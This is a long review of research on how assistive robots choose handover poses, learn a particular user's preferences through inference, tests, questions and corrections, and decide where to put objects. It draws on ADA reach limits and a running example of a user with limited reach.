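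*Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* uses gaze as well as speech. The person looks at a picture of the scene on a monitor and asks for an object. In scenes with several similar objects, the system found the right one 48% of the time from words alone, 83% from gaze alone and 96% from both. If the person says who should hold which part, the robot follows that instruction. Otherwise, it predicts how a hand would grasp the object and keeps clear of the area the hand would need.

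The robot's grip was correct in 92% of tests when the person had stated a preference and in 76% when the system had to predict it. Stating the part also cut handover time from 55 seconds to 43, because the robot could skip the prediction. A stated preference therefore worked better than a model of the average hand, but only if the robot understood it. "Give me the knife by its handle" could mean that either the robot or the person should hold the handle. The paper's general rule for sentences that begin "give me" would assign the handle to the robot, but its list of examples assigns it to the person.

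A single prediction also ignores that people use the same object in different ways. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) describes GENESIS-Handover, a method in which an image generator draws several pictures of a hand doing the task. The method converts each picture into a three-dimensional arrangement of hand and object, then picks the one closest to the shape of the receiver's actual hand. Twelve people each took five objects handed over with this method and with an older one that predicts a single region where people are likely to hold the object. They could use the object without adjusting it in 16 of 60 handovers with GENESIS-Handover, compared with 6 of 60 with the older method, and eight of the twelve preferred GENESIS-Handover.

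Even with the newer method, people adjusted the object or failed to use it in 44 of 60 handovers. The robot's camera could see the receiver's hand at the start of only 37 of the 85 recorded handovers. One participant complained that the robot had presented the mug upside down, with the handle easy to reach. HERB had done the same 15 years earlier. The new system had no information about the direction of gravity, so it couldn't account for tea spilling from an upside-down mug.

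| System | What the robot works from | How it chooses the place | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactHandover | Object's shape | Lowest torque and joint displacement, between waist and shoulder | Simulated standing figure |
| Intent-Handover | Speech and a picture of the scene | Distance for an elbow at a right angle | 30 people aged 22 to 35 |
| Multimodal intent system | Speech, gaze and a picture of the scene | Fixed in advance | 10 people |
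| GENESIS-Handover | Object, task and the receiver's hand | Follows the receiver's hand | 12 people |

### One direct comparison

The success rates that the teams reported for these systems can't be compared, because each team chose its own objects and definition of success. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on the same 16 objects, first in simulation and then on a real robot with 30 people. In simulation, ContactHandover succeeded in 66.2% of trials and Intent-Handover in 67.9%. With real people, ContactHandover's success rate fell to 56.7%, while Intent-Handover's rose to 73.3%.

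People also rated ContactHandover lowest of the four for comfort and safety. Its average safety score was 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for Intent-Handover, although it had been the least likely to touch the receiver's hand in simulation. The researchers blame camera noise, which led it to misjudge the contact points and put the gripper over the part people wanted to hold, and this evidently felt unsafe even if the gripper never touched anyone.

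This is better evidence for a clear handle than for Intent-Handover as a whole, because the same laboratory built that system and ran the comparison. The researchers also changed ContactHandover, replacing its choice of place with a point 15 cm above the palm and having it choose the orientation that avoided collisions instead of the one that brought the contact points closest to the eyes. The original method might have done better or worse. The 2026 paper's average planning and movement times for Intent-Handover in simulation match, to a hundredth of a second, the 2025 paper's times for trials with people, so one set is probably mislabeled.

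### What the systems assume about the hand

All of these methods assume that the person's hand can do what most hands can. ContactHandover assumes the person will touch an object where 50 other people touched it. Intent-Handover predicts the hand from recordings of people handling objects and assumes that the wrist bends back 15 degrees. The multimodal system aims for the standard places where people hold things, unless the person says otherwise. GENESIS-Handover adapts to the hand it detects, but if someone cannot open their fingers before reaching the object, the shape of their hand gives little information about how they mean to hold it.

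None of these methods accounts for grip strength, which can change the part of an object the robot should leave free. Suppose Ruth's mug weighs 400 grams when full and its center is 6 cm from the fingers that hold the handle. To keep the mug from tipping, the fingers have to resist a twist of about 0.24 newton meters. A person with weak or painful fingers may therefore avoid the handle and cup an insulated mug in both hands, which nearly eliminates the twist. The robot should then leave the sides free and could hold the mug by the handle, which every system here would count as a mistake.

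The person also needs enough strength to make the robot let go. HERB releases the object when it senses a pull, and Intent-Handover does so when the force on its gripper passes a preset threshold. If the person cannot pull that hard, the robot keeps hold of the mug. The right threshold depends on the person, but no participant in these trials was recruited for having a weak hand.

A person can solve some of this by saying how they will hold the object, so the multimodal system's 92% is encouraging. But its commands cover only which part of the object the person and the robot should each hold. A person can't use them to say "with both hands" or "I can't pull very hard."

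### Reach as the limit, preference within it

The evidence favors using both methods, with calculation first. The robot should rule out every configuration that the person cannot take, given their own reach and grip, and then any that would spill a drink or present a blade. Learned preferences should decide only among those that remain. Cakmak and colleagues similarly proposed in 2011 that a planner should keep the object reachable and, where possible, upright and visible with its handle accessible.

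The order matters because a single combined score would let a strong preference outweigh the fact that a person can't reach the object. Suppose the robot scores each configuration from 0 to 1 for how much people like it and for how easily Ruth can reach it, then adds the two scores. A mug held high might get 0.9 for liking and 0 for reach, while one held low might get 0.4 for each. The robot would choose the high mug, 0.9 to 0.8, even though Ruth can't reach it. If the robot treats reach as a limit instead, it rules out the high mug before comparing preferences.

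If a hard limit is wrong, the robot will never offer the configurations it has mistakenly ruled out, even if the person would have preferred them. Estimates of reach can be badly wrong, as the trials that used handovers as probes showed, so a robot should use the hard limit only to rule out configurations that are clearly impossible or unsafe. For doubtful ones, it could offer the object and be ready to bring it closer.

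Parts of this combination have been tested, but not the whole. In ContactHandover's simulations, a calculated place with a random orientation and no contact map gave 50.0% success, and adding the learned grip and orientation raised it to 68.5%. That supports calculating the place and learning the grip and orientation, but only for a healthy standing figure. Intent-Handover tested a calculated place with real people, but its calculation relies on the neutral posture with the elbow at a right angle, so it fails for the person with the stiff elbow.

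Ardón and colleagues came closest to including impairment, by learning how people with different levels of arm mobility preferred objects to be delivered, but their respondents judged animated clips. Lagomarsino and Tassi planned around each person's restricted joints on a real robot, but did not learn people's preferences. None of these teams has combined a measured limit on one person's reach with a learned preference and tested the result with someone whose arm or hand is impaired.

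## How can a robot infer a preference from the way someone takes an object?

Most of the learned preferences described so far came from other people, so a robot that relies on them will hold Ruth's mug the way other people like it. But Ruth chooses how to take a mug each time, and a robot could learn her preferences from those choices. *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers* (Bestick, Pandya and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for doing this. In earlier work, members of the team had assumed a formula for comfort that seemed reasonable. They later doubted that it was right even for the average person, and they expected larger differences among people whose age, injury or disability restricts their movement.

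### Each handover as a question

In this method, each way of holding out an object works as a question, and the person's way of taking it is the answer.

1. The robot chooses a grip and a pose for the object. Its choice leaves the person a set Q of arm postures in which they could take the object.
2. The person takes it in one of those postures, q.
3. The robot holds many guesses about the person's preferences. For each guess, λ, it calculates how likely the person was to choose q.
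4. It gives more weight to the guesses that made q likely and less to the others.

Each guess describes a cost function:

C(q) = w₁(q₁ − q₁\*)² + w₂(q₂ − q₂\*)² + …

Here q₁ and q₂ are joint angles, and the starred angles define the person's most comfortable posture. The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the person minds moving each joint away from that posture. In the formulas of earlier sections, designers fixed such numbers in advance, but here the robot has to estimate them.

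People don't always take an object in the easiest way, so the method assumes only that cheaper postures are more likely:

P(q | Q, λ) = e^(−C(q; λ)) ÷ the sum of e^(−C(q′; λ)) over every posture q′ in Q.

Each guess's new weight is proportional to its old weight times this probability. The robot tracks the guesses with a particle filter, as Semeraro and colleagues later did for joint limits.

Suppose Ruth can take the mug in two ways. She can raise her upper arm 30 degrees from its comfortable position and leave her elbow alone, or bend her elbow 30 degrees and leave her shoulder alone. The robot starts with two equally likely guesses, that she minds moving her shoulder more or that she minds moving her elbow more. Under the first guess, the shoulder movement has a penalty of 2 and the elbow movement 0.5. Under the second, the penalties are reversed. (These numbers are invented.) Ruth bends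 her elbow. That choice has a probability of 0.82 if she minds the shoulder more and 0.18 if she minds the elbow more, so the odds that she minds the shoulder more move from 50:50 to 82:18.

The robot learns about a preference from a movement only if the person could have moved differently. If the robot had held the mug so that Ruth could take it only by bending her elbow, that movement would have had a probability of 1 under both guesses, and the odds would have stayed at 50:50.

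### Comfortable offers and informative ones

The robot also has to choose its next offer, and Bestick and colleagues compared two ways to do this. A passive robot makes the offer it expects to be most comfortable. For each of its guesses about the person's preferences, it finds the most comfortable posture the offer allows, and it picks the offer with the lowest average discomfort across those guesses. It learns from the person's response only as a side effect.

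An active robot makes the offer it expects to learn most from. It picks the offer with the largest value of

H(beliefs now) − expected H(beliefs after the person's response),

where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two equally likely guesses, H is 1 bit. In the example, either response to the two-way offer would leave the odds at 82:18 one way or the other, which has an entropy of about 0.69 bits. The offer is therefore worth about 0.31 bits.

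The robot could instead hold the mug so that Ruth can take it in only one way, with a discomfort of 0.3 under both guesses. The passive robot prefers this offer, because even the most comfortable posture in the two-way offer has a discomfort of 0.5. But it learns nothing from her response, so it will keep making the same offer and never find out which joint she minds moving. The active robot makes the two-way offer, which is slightly less comfortable. Ideally, a robot would balance comfort now against comfort later, but Bestick and colleagues found that too demanding to compute.

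### Simulated arms and five people

The researchers first simulated people whose preferences they knew. In 50 trials with a two-joint arm, the robot could choose from eight offers and make up to five handovers. The active robot learned both the comfortable posture and the joint weights fastest. The passive robot estimated the posture reasonably well but never converged on the weights, probably because its offers kept the arm near the comfortable posture, where the weights hardly affect the cost. However, the active robot's offers were less comfortable, especially once the passive robot had a decent estimate.

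The results were similar with a seven-joint arm and two real objects, bicycle handlebars and a bicycle lock. The passive robot predicted new choices worse after trying to learn the weights than before. The active robot did better because it favored the handlebars, whose two grips are far apart and give the person two very different options.

Five people aged 20 to 28 then took the same objects from a real robot. Each person had five handovers with the active program and five with the passive one, followed by 16 test handovers. The active program predicted people's choices better after one or two handovers, but the passive one then caught up. Four of the five said they preferred the passive program, although both averaged 4.8 out of 5 for physical ease.

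That preference is hard to interpret. The active program offered only the handlebars and the passive program only the lock, so people may have been comparing the objects rather than the programs. The active session also came first, which may have affected their preference. Because the researchers could not measure arm postures accurately in real time, the robot recorded only which of two grips the person used and took the posture from a model specified in advance. The estimates therefore depend partly on the kind of assumption that the method was supposed to replace.

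The experiment showed that a robot can predict people's choices better after a few ordinary handovers, but it did not test whether the robot could use those predictions to make deliveries more comfortable. The active method would also have fewer options with Ruth, because when she asks for tea, the robot can't bring handlebars instead and can vary only how it holds the mug.

Later work supports the idea that people dislike being offered options chosen only for how informative they are. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, had 14 people aged 19 to 32 teach a robot arm how to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small social robot how to gesture. In each round, people watched three movements and ranked them. One program chose the most informative movements, another searched near the movements that the person had ranked highly, and a third also searched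 near those movements but made sure the three it showed were clearly different. People then ranked the programs from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), and the average was 0.63 for the first, 0.89 for the second and 1.48 for the third.

According to the researchers, the most informative movements are those the robot's current estimate rates as equally good, and as the estimate improves, those movements tend to be mediocre, so the person sees no progress even though the robot is learning. Ruth's robot could copy the third program by noticeably varying the mug's position, but only among places similar to those she has already liked.

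Scheidemann and colleagues raise a different objection, that methods based on comfort leave out what the person will do with the object next. A robot that learned only from Ruth's arm posture could repeat the mistake HERB's planner made with the upside-down mug.

### Unable or unwilling?

Suppose Ruth doesn't take the mug whenever the robot holds it high. She may be unable to raise her arm that far, or she may be able to but dislike it. Offering the mug low, even a hundred times, won't help the robot tell which is true, because she will take it either way.

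High offers provide some evidence about whether she is unable to raise her arm or merely dislikes raising it. Suppose she refuses a high offer with probability 0.95 if she is unable and 0.6 if she merely dislikes it. (The remaining 0.05 allows for days when she reaches the object by leaning.) Each refusal multiplies the odds in favor of inability by 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.58, so three refusals multiply them by about 4.

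| Response to high offers | Probability that she is unable |
|---|---|
| None made yet | 50% |
| One refusal | 61% |
| Two refusals | 71% |
| Three refusals | 80% |
| Three refusals, then one acceptance | 33% |

One acceptance outweighs three refusals because it is eight times as likely if she only dislikes high offers as it is under the other explanation (0.4 against 0.05). If she never accepts, the robot needs seven refusals to raise the probability of the other explanation above 95%. Each refusal means a failed or unpleasant reach for her, or at least a wait while the robot lowers the mug.

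The calculation also treats the refusals as independent. If Ruth's shoulder aches this morning, she may refuse three times for the same temporary reason, and the three refusals then provide little more evidence than one. The robot could spread the tests over several days, but it would take longer to learn her preference.

For an ordinary cup of tea, it isn't worth testing whether Ruth dislikes reaching up or is unable to, because the robot should hold the mug low either way. The test matters if its result would change what the robot does. For example, if clutter leaves only a high place to hold the mug, Ruth can still take it if she dislikes reaching up, but not if she is unable to.

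The robot can also miss one of the two explanations. In Bestick and colleagues' method, it calculates the set Q from a model of the arm. If the model includes postures that Ruth can't adopt, the robot will treat her avoidance of them as a preference. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error in general, and gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

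In simulations on simple grids, such errors usually did no harm because the robot still chose the same route. The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed the person could choose the best option and also left out options the person did have. The loss could then be about ten times as large as in the related cases. A robot that models only Ruth's right arm and assumes it is healthy makes both mistakes. If she takes the mug with her left hand, which the robot's model ruled out, Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe default. The problem is also a reason to estimate what a person can reach before inferring what they like.

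### Ratings, body signals and other people's handovers

A robot can get more information from each handover by asking the person to judge it. In Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee's *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016), people took a 1.5-liter water bottle from a robot arm at different speeds. They then rated the handover from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than another. The robot used the answers to adjust seven settings, which controlled how stiffly its arm resisted a push, how its fingers opened as the person took the weight, and when it followed the person's hand.

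A statistical model estimated the rating r that each combination of settings would get, including combinations nobody had tried. It treated comparisons as noisy:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) ÷ (√2 × σ)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ measures how inconsistent people's answers are. If A deserves one point more than B and σ is 1, the person will prefer A about 76% of the time.

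Kupcsik and colleagues' robot needed 40 handovers before its first adjustment and 10 more for each one after that. At four mugs a day, Ruth would have to rate handovers for ten days before the robot changed anything. Over five complete runs, the average rating estimated by the model rose from 6.8 to about 8, but these estimates come from a few people and a single bottle. The arm became more yielding, so the bottle turned more easily with the person's hand. The robot did not learn where people like to take things, since it moved the bottle toward the person's hand.

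Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, used measurements instead of opinions. "Coefficiency" means efficiency for the pair as a whole. Their score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (attention and promptness + posture + robot energy saved) ÷ 3.

The first number is higher if the person looks toward the object and starts moving soon after the robot does. The second depends on the worst posture during the handover, judged by how close the joints come to their limits. The researchers included the robot's energy because a robot that contorts itself to spare the person can move slowly and awkwardly, which the person may find unpleasant.

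Twelve healthy people, with an average age of 26, each took a mug 50 times and put it under a coffee machine. The robot chose among 12 combinations of handle angle, distance and speed. It tried each combination once, then favored those with high average scores, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried.

The combinations the robot chose had a median score 10.6% higher than the others, but part of that gain is automatic because it chose them for their high scores. Comparing its choices with what people said they preferred is a better test. The robot matched the preferred distance for nine of the 12 people and the preferred speed for nine, while random guessing would match about six for each. It matched the preferred handle angle for seven, compared with about four by guessing. The signals contain some information about preferences, but the robot was wrong for many people. It also measured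 posture only at the right wrist and elbow, so it would have missed any strain in Ruth's shoulder.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined demonstrations with preferences in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*. They recorded 1,000 handovers between people in which the receiver was walking. Their robot finds the recordings in which the receiver's path is most similar to a new person's, then blends the givers' movements to predict where a human giver's hand would go. On recordings not used for training, its predictions were off by about 5.5 cm, or 6.2 cm if the receiver wandered or paused.

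The researchers then used 20 rounds of preference learning to tune the arm's stiffness and damping, how far ahead the robot predicted, and how hard a person had to pull before it let go. Eight people rated the tuned robot's comfort 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for a robot that delivered the object to a person standing still, and the average time fell from 6.9 to 3.2 seconds. They preferred the tuned settings to random ones, a weak baseline, in 29 of 40 choices.

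Although this project used by far the most data, it provided the least information about any one person. Everyone got the same settings, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge do not account for differences in height or walking speed. The recordings would help little with Ruth's tea, because she isn't walking toward the robot. The tuned robot also requires a pull of about 7 newtons, which could be too much for someone with a weak hand.

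### Politeness, practice and fatigue

All of these methods assume that people's behavior consistently reflects their preferences, but this was not true of two participants in Lagomarsino and colleagues' study. One woman forced herself to concentrate and took the mug the same way every time, even when the settings were far from what she wanted. The robot could learn nothing from her behavior, so its energy use alone determined the result. One man became distracted when the robot moved in ways he found easy to predict, so the movements he could follow best scored lower.

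The researchers don't say why the woman tried so hard, but a polite user could have the same effect by taking every mug promptly and hiding any discomfort. Politeness can distort ratings too. The eight ALS patients described earlier gave both delivery methods the top score for satisfaction, yet split evenly when they had to choose. A robot should therefore ask Ruth which of two deliveries she preferred rather than whether the last one was good.

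People also change as they get used to a robot. In Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues' *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2023), 68 people each took eight objects from a robot that always held them out in the same place. The robot let go when it detected a pull of 3 newtons, or after ten seconds. Some people pulled at once, some paused before pulling, and others held the object and waited, sometimes telling the robot to let go. Over the session, 48 of the 68 changed how they pulled or whether they used one hand or two, and 27 of them switched between pulling and not pulling.

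Their early behavior therefore partly reflected what they thought the robot would do. If Ruth grips the mug with both hands on the first day, she may not trust the gripper yet. Like the particle filter for joint limits, the update rule of Bestick and colleagues doesn't allow for such changes. It also doesn't allow for fatigue, which may lead a person to refuse an object held high that they would have accepted earlier. A robot could reduce both errors by giving less weight to the first few handovers and by keeping its tests short.

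### Permission to test

When a robot offers an object in a particular way to learn from the person's response, it runs a small experiment on that person. Unlike a participant in a study, Ruth has not agreed to this by asking for tea. If the robot tests her response by holding her mug slightly too high, she has to reach awkwardly and will probably think it made a mistake. The results may also be sensitive, since a record of her refusals over several months could reveal that her shoulder is getting worse. She should decide who sees that record.

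The robot could ask Ruth to agree to short test sessions with something light, such as the television remote. It would announce each test and stop when she told it to. Otherwise, it would make each offer as comfortable as possible and learn what it could from her responses. If she declined the tests, she would lose little, since the passive program in Bestick and colleagues' experiment caught up after a couple of handovers.

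Announcing a test will affect the results, because people may try harder when they know about it. Test sessions are therefore better for finding out what Ruth can do, and ordinary deliveries for finding out what she usually chooses.

### Correcting the robot by speech or touch

The robot needs fewer tests if Ruth can correct it as it moves. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system that lets a person change a robot's position, speed and force by talking to it. A language model halves the speed for "Go slower" and reduces it less for "Go slightly slower", and no single command can change anything by more than a factor of three. If someone asks the robot to slow down near a particular part of the body, the effect fades with distance, to about 61% of its full strength at 7 cm.

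If the person says something unclear, such as "This doesn't feel good," the robot changes nothing and asks an open question. Eighteen older adults used the system in three assistive tasks, including scratching an itch. They rated the robot as more interactive and transparent when it replied than when it made changes silently. However, BRIDGE corrects the movement in progress and does not build a lasting model of the person's preferences, so Ruth might have to say "a bit lower" every day.

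Robots can learn something more lasting from touch. In Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues' *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (2023), the person takes hold of the robot's arm and guides it through the movement they want. The robot describes each movement by features such as its height above the table, its distance from an obstacle and its speed. It then updates the weight it gives each feature:

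new weight = old weight + α × (feature total for the person's movement − feature total for the robot's movement).

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If Ruth guides the mug along a lower path than the robot had planned, the robot gives less weight to height and will plan lower paths in other situations too. In a user study, non-experts taught the robot preferences they had chosen themselves in a few rounds. But they had to guide the arm through the whole movement, which could take Ruth more effort than reaching for the mug herself.

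Speech and touch can also conflict. *QuickLAP* (2025) describes a system that combines the two. One participant told the robot to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly pushing it toward the obstacle. Language alone worked well with simulated users, but real people were often inconsistent or vague, so the researchers argue that robots also need physical corrections.

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections to a robot arm over five stages. The robot's performance held up, while rival methods got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. The researchers had assigned preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study shows that a robot can learn from imprecise corrections, but it doesn't show whether people can put into words a preference they have never thought about.

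### When to ask

Asking is often the quickest way to choose between explanations. Suppose the robot asks Ruth whether she can't lift her arm that high or would just rather not, and she has a 90% chance of answering correctly whichever is true. If the robot considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand, her answer makes the one she gives 90% likely. That is a bigger shift than three refused mugs would produce, and she doesn't have to reach for anything.

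The way a robot asks about preferences greatly affects how much effort it takes to answer. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) had ten adults with paralysis watch videos of a robot bringing things to someone in a kitchen, to learn how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay. A questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. A full set of comparisons would have required 153 choices, but participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants found free comments much less demanding than the comparisons.

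Shankar and colleagues then used a language model to infer the reason behind each comment, using a framework from occupational therapy. For example, someone may want a slower robot because of a physical limitation or because they need to feel safe. Ruth's high mugs are similarly ambiguous. Participants and three occupational therapists judged the resulting rules appropriate. The researchers did not compare them with rules based on the questionnaire, and they deliberately left handovers out of the study.

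A direct answer is also useful when the person knows what they want, such as which part of the object to hold. But people can be mistaken about themselves. If Ruth hasn't tried to raise her arm for months, she may say she can't, even though she could. A gentle test she has agreed to would then be more reliable than her answer.

Inference is most useful for details that people can't easily describe, such as the exact angle of a handle, and for people who have trouble speaking. A robot handing someone a mug could start by holding it low, where the person can take it comfortably, and note which hand they use and how they turn the handle. It would ask a question only when it had two explanations for what the person did, and each called for a different way of handing over the mug.

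## Where should a robot put things that the person will fetch later?

The robot can see how Ruth takes a mug from its gripper, but it may not see her fetch the kettle it put away after washing up. She might not look for the kettle until the next morning, while the robot is charging in another room. Most research on this problem therefore has the robot learn from how the person has arranged things before.

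Roboticists call this task object rearrangement. To decide where an object goes, the robot can use the person's earlier arrangements and what is already on the shelves. For example, if someone has kept peanut butter in two different places, the earlier arrangements don't settle where it goes, but bread on the bottom shelf suggests that sandwich ingredients go there now.

### Learning from earlier arrangements

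Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, built a test called PARSEC that uses both sources. They had 72 online workers each arrange six sets of household objects in one of 15 virtual pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers or display shelves. The workers left out any objects that seemed irrelevant. This gave 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object.

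For each test, the researchers set aside one of a person's six arrangements and gave the program the other five. They removed some or all of the objects from the sixth and had the program predict where those objects should go. Varying which objects they removed produced about 110,000 examples.

Their own program, ContextSortLM, relies on a language model (GPT-4) and works in three steps.

1. The model writes rules that describe each earlier arrangement, such as which shelf holds the mugs.
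2. It merges the rules into one structured list, which can give an object several acceptable places.
3. The program writes out the current contents of the shelves as lines of code, each placing one object, and the model continues the code with lines for the missing objects.

The researchers compared it with earlier programs by counting how often each chose the surface the person had used.

| Program | Learns from | Correct surface |
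|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 59% |
| APRICOT, without the questions it normally asks | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 53% |
| TidyBot | One earlier arrangement, chosen at random | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current shelves | 37% |

Three other methods that did not use language models scored between 23% and 28%.

The researchers also asked 108 people to judge the top four programs on 36 cases. In environments with several kinds of surface, the judges rated ContextSortLM's arrangement a perfect match for the person's preferences 61% of the time, compared with 7% for APRICOT's. Where all the shelves were alike, APRICOT did slightly better.

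When the shelves were fairly empty, all the programs were better at grouping similar objects than at choosing the right surface. The surface matters more to Ruth, because keeping the mugs together doesn't help her if they are all on the top shelf. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this, since it counts a mug one shelf too high the same as one shelf too low.

### Declining to place an object

PARSEC assumes that every object belongs somewhere in the cabinet. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, describe APOLLO, which can decline to place one. It trains a small model for each person and environment on five earlier arrangements. The model represents every object and surface as a list of 32 numbers and scores each pairing by

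score = x · (s + c + αg) + b.

Here x is the object, s is the surface, c is the average of the objects already on that surface, and g is a summary of the whole scene. The model learns α, the weight given to g, and b, a constant for each surface. It treats "unplaced" as one more surface, so it compares leaving the object unplaced with putting it on each real surface.

APOLLO converts the scores to probabilities and subtracts the second-highest from the highest. If the difference is below a threshold, it prompts a language model about the object, using ContextSortLM's prompts. With a threshold of 0.05, for example, APOLLO would use the language model if the counter had a probability of 0.46 and the shelf 0.43, but not if they had probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10.

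On PARSEC, APOLLO chose the correct surface 61% of the time and queried the language model for only 23% of objects. ContextSortLM and the small model alone each scored 59%.

To test declining, Collin and Ayub had a language model generate a second dataset, APOR. It contains 900 arrangements by 30 simulated people, who follow ten invented styles. One style groups everything strictly by category, another displays as much as possible, and "LowReach" uses only low and middle surfaces.

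| Program | All objects | Objects that had a place | Objects to leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| APOLLO's small model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

Averaged over the ten styles, about 30% of the objects were meant to stay unplaced, so a robot that never put anything away would score roughly 30% and beat ContextSortLM. On LowReach, the same robot would score 25%, which is above ContextSortLM's 22% and only slightly below APOLLO's 29%.

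APOLLO also declines only when the object doesn't belong in the person's arrangement. It doesn't check whether the person could get the object back.

### Four reasons for putting something somewhere

These programs predict where people put things without explaining why. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, propose four reasons:

- spatial practicality, or putting things where they fit the layout of the room;
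- habitual convenience, or keeping frequently used things easy to reach;
- semantic coherence, or keeping things together if people use them together;
- commonsense appropriateness, or putting things where most people would expect them.

The researchers had 63 people, with an average age of 32, drag objects into place in a virtual kitchen and living room. In each room, participants arranged one set of objects from scratch and rearranged another. After each task, they rated their satisfaction with the result and how much they agreed with 12 statements, three for each reason. One statement was "I considered how often I use each item when deciding placement."

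The answers fell into four groups that mostly matched the four reasons and together explained 61% of the variation. But the reasons overlapped. One of the statements about habit fell into the same group as the spatial ones, perhaps because keeping mugs near the kettle is both a routine and a sensible use of space.

When people rated an arrangement one standard deviation higher for spatial practicality or semantic coherence, their odds of higher satisfaction were about three times as high. The odds were 1.9 times as high for habitual convenience and 1.6 times as high for commonsense appropriateness, though the result for commonsense appropriateness was not statistically significant. People were rating their own arrangements, so these results don't show that they would be as pleased with a robot's.

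Participants differed widely in where they put things. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was 0.27, where 1 means identical, which corresponds to putting roughly 43% of the objects in the same place.

The researchers then gave a planning program each person's weights for the four reasons and compared its arrangements with those of four participants. It matched 80% and 90% of placements in the two kitchen cases, and 40% and 60% in the two living room cases. Copying the arrangement of another participant chosen at random would match about half the placements in a kitchen and just over a third in a living room, so the planner beat random copying by a clearly wider margin in the kitchen. The planner also put crackers in the fridge and, twice, a throw pillow in a decorative bowl.

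Habitual convenience comes closest to measuring reach. The planner calculates it as

convenience = 1 − average of (frequency of use − accessibility of the place)²,

with both quantities between 0 and 1. If the kettle has a frequency of 1 and its shelf an accessibility of 0.9, the penalty for the kettle is only 0.01. If Ruth can't reach the shelf, its accessibility for her is 0 and the penalty should be 1. But Fashae and colleagues estimated accessibility from where participants had put things, so a shelf that was handy for most of them counts as handy for her.

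The formula also favors hard-to-reach places for rarely used things. That makes sense for a fondue set, but not for an inhaler that someone needs twice a year in a hurry.

### What the datasets leave out

None of the three datasets records a person's measured reach, posture, eyesight or memory. PARSEC stores the name of each object and a surface such as "top-right shelf", but not the surface's height above the floor. A language model generated APOR's LowReach style to represent someone with limited reach. Fashae and colleagues recorded age and free comments. One participant mentioned preferring a drawer for spice jars because of height, but the researchers did not measure how high that person could reach.

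Arranging objects on a screen also hides the problem, because dragging a kettle to the top shelf with a mouse takes no more effort than dragging it to the counter.

Records from a real home could contain some of this information indirectly. If Ruth had put everything away herself since she began using a wheelchair, every recorded place would be one she could reach. But the records would mislead the robot if they dated from before then, or if a caregiver who can stand had put things away. A program that groups similar things may also put a new teapot beside the old ones on a shelf that Ruth no longer uses.

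A planner designed to keep shelves accessible may keep them accessible to the robot rather than to the person. *Semantic- and Density-Aware Planning for Accessibility-Preserving Multi-Object Placement* (Wingender, Dengler and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that puts groceries near similar items and avoids blocking empty parts of the shelf. The robot calculates what its own arm could still reach, but not what the owner could reach.

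### Limits from accessibility standards

A designer could instead set fixed limits. The U.S. Access Board's *Americans with Disabilities Act Accessibility Standards* give these maximum heights above the floor for adults:

| Direction of reach | Depth of the reach or obstruction | Highest point |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, unobstructed | None | 48 in (122 cm) |
| Forward, over an obstruction | Up to 20 in (51 cm) | 48 in (122 cm) |
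| Forward, over an obstruction | More than 20 and up to 25 in (63.5 cm) | 44 in (112 cm) |
| Sideways | Up to 10 in (25.5 cm) | 48 in (122 cm) |
| Sideways, over an obstruction | More than 10 and up to 24 in (61 cm) | 46 in (117 cm) |

For unobstructed reaches, the lowest permitted point is 15 inches (38 cm). A forward reach over a counter also requires clear floor space that extends under the counter at least as far as the person has to reach.

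These are building rules, not measurements of any one person. The Department of Justice's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design* (2010) set minimum requirements for fixed elements in new or altered government, public and commercial facilities, so they generally don't apply to a private kitchen like Ruth's. Corada's *36 CFR Parts 1190 and 1191 ADA and ABA Accessibility Guidelines* reproduces the requirement that at least half of the shelf space in kitchen storage be accessible, so up to half can be out of range even where the rules apply.

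Measurements of wheelchair users support some of these limits better than others. D'Souza, Steinfeld and colleagues (*Functional Reach Capability for Wheeled Mobility Users*, 2011) recruited 495 wheelchair and scooter users, 375 of whom could grasp an object and reach above the shoulder. These people placed an empty 56-gram canister as far away as they could on shelves at different heights. When reaching sideways, at least 95% of each group could manage 122 cm.

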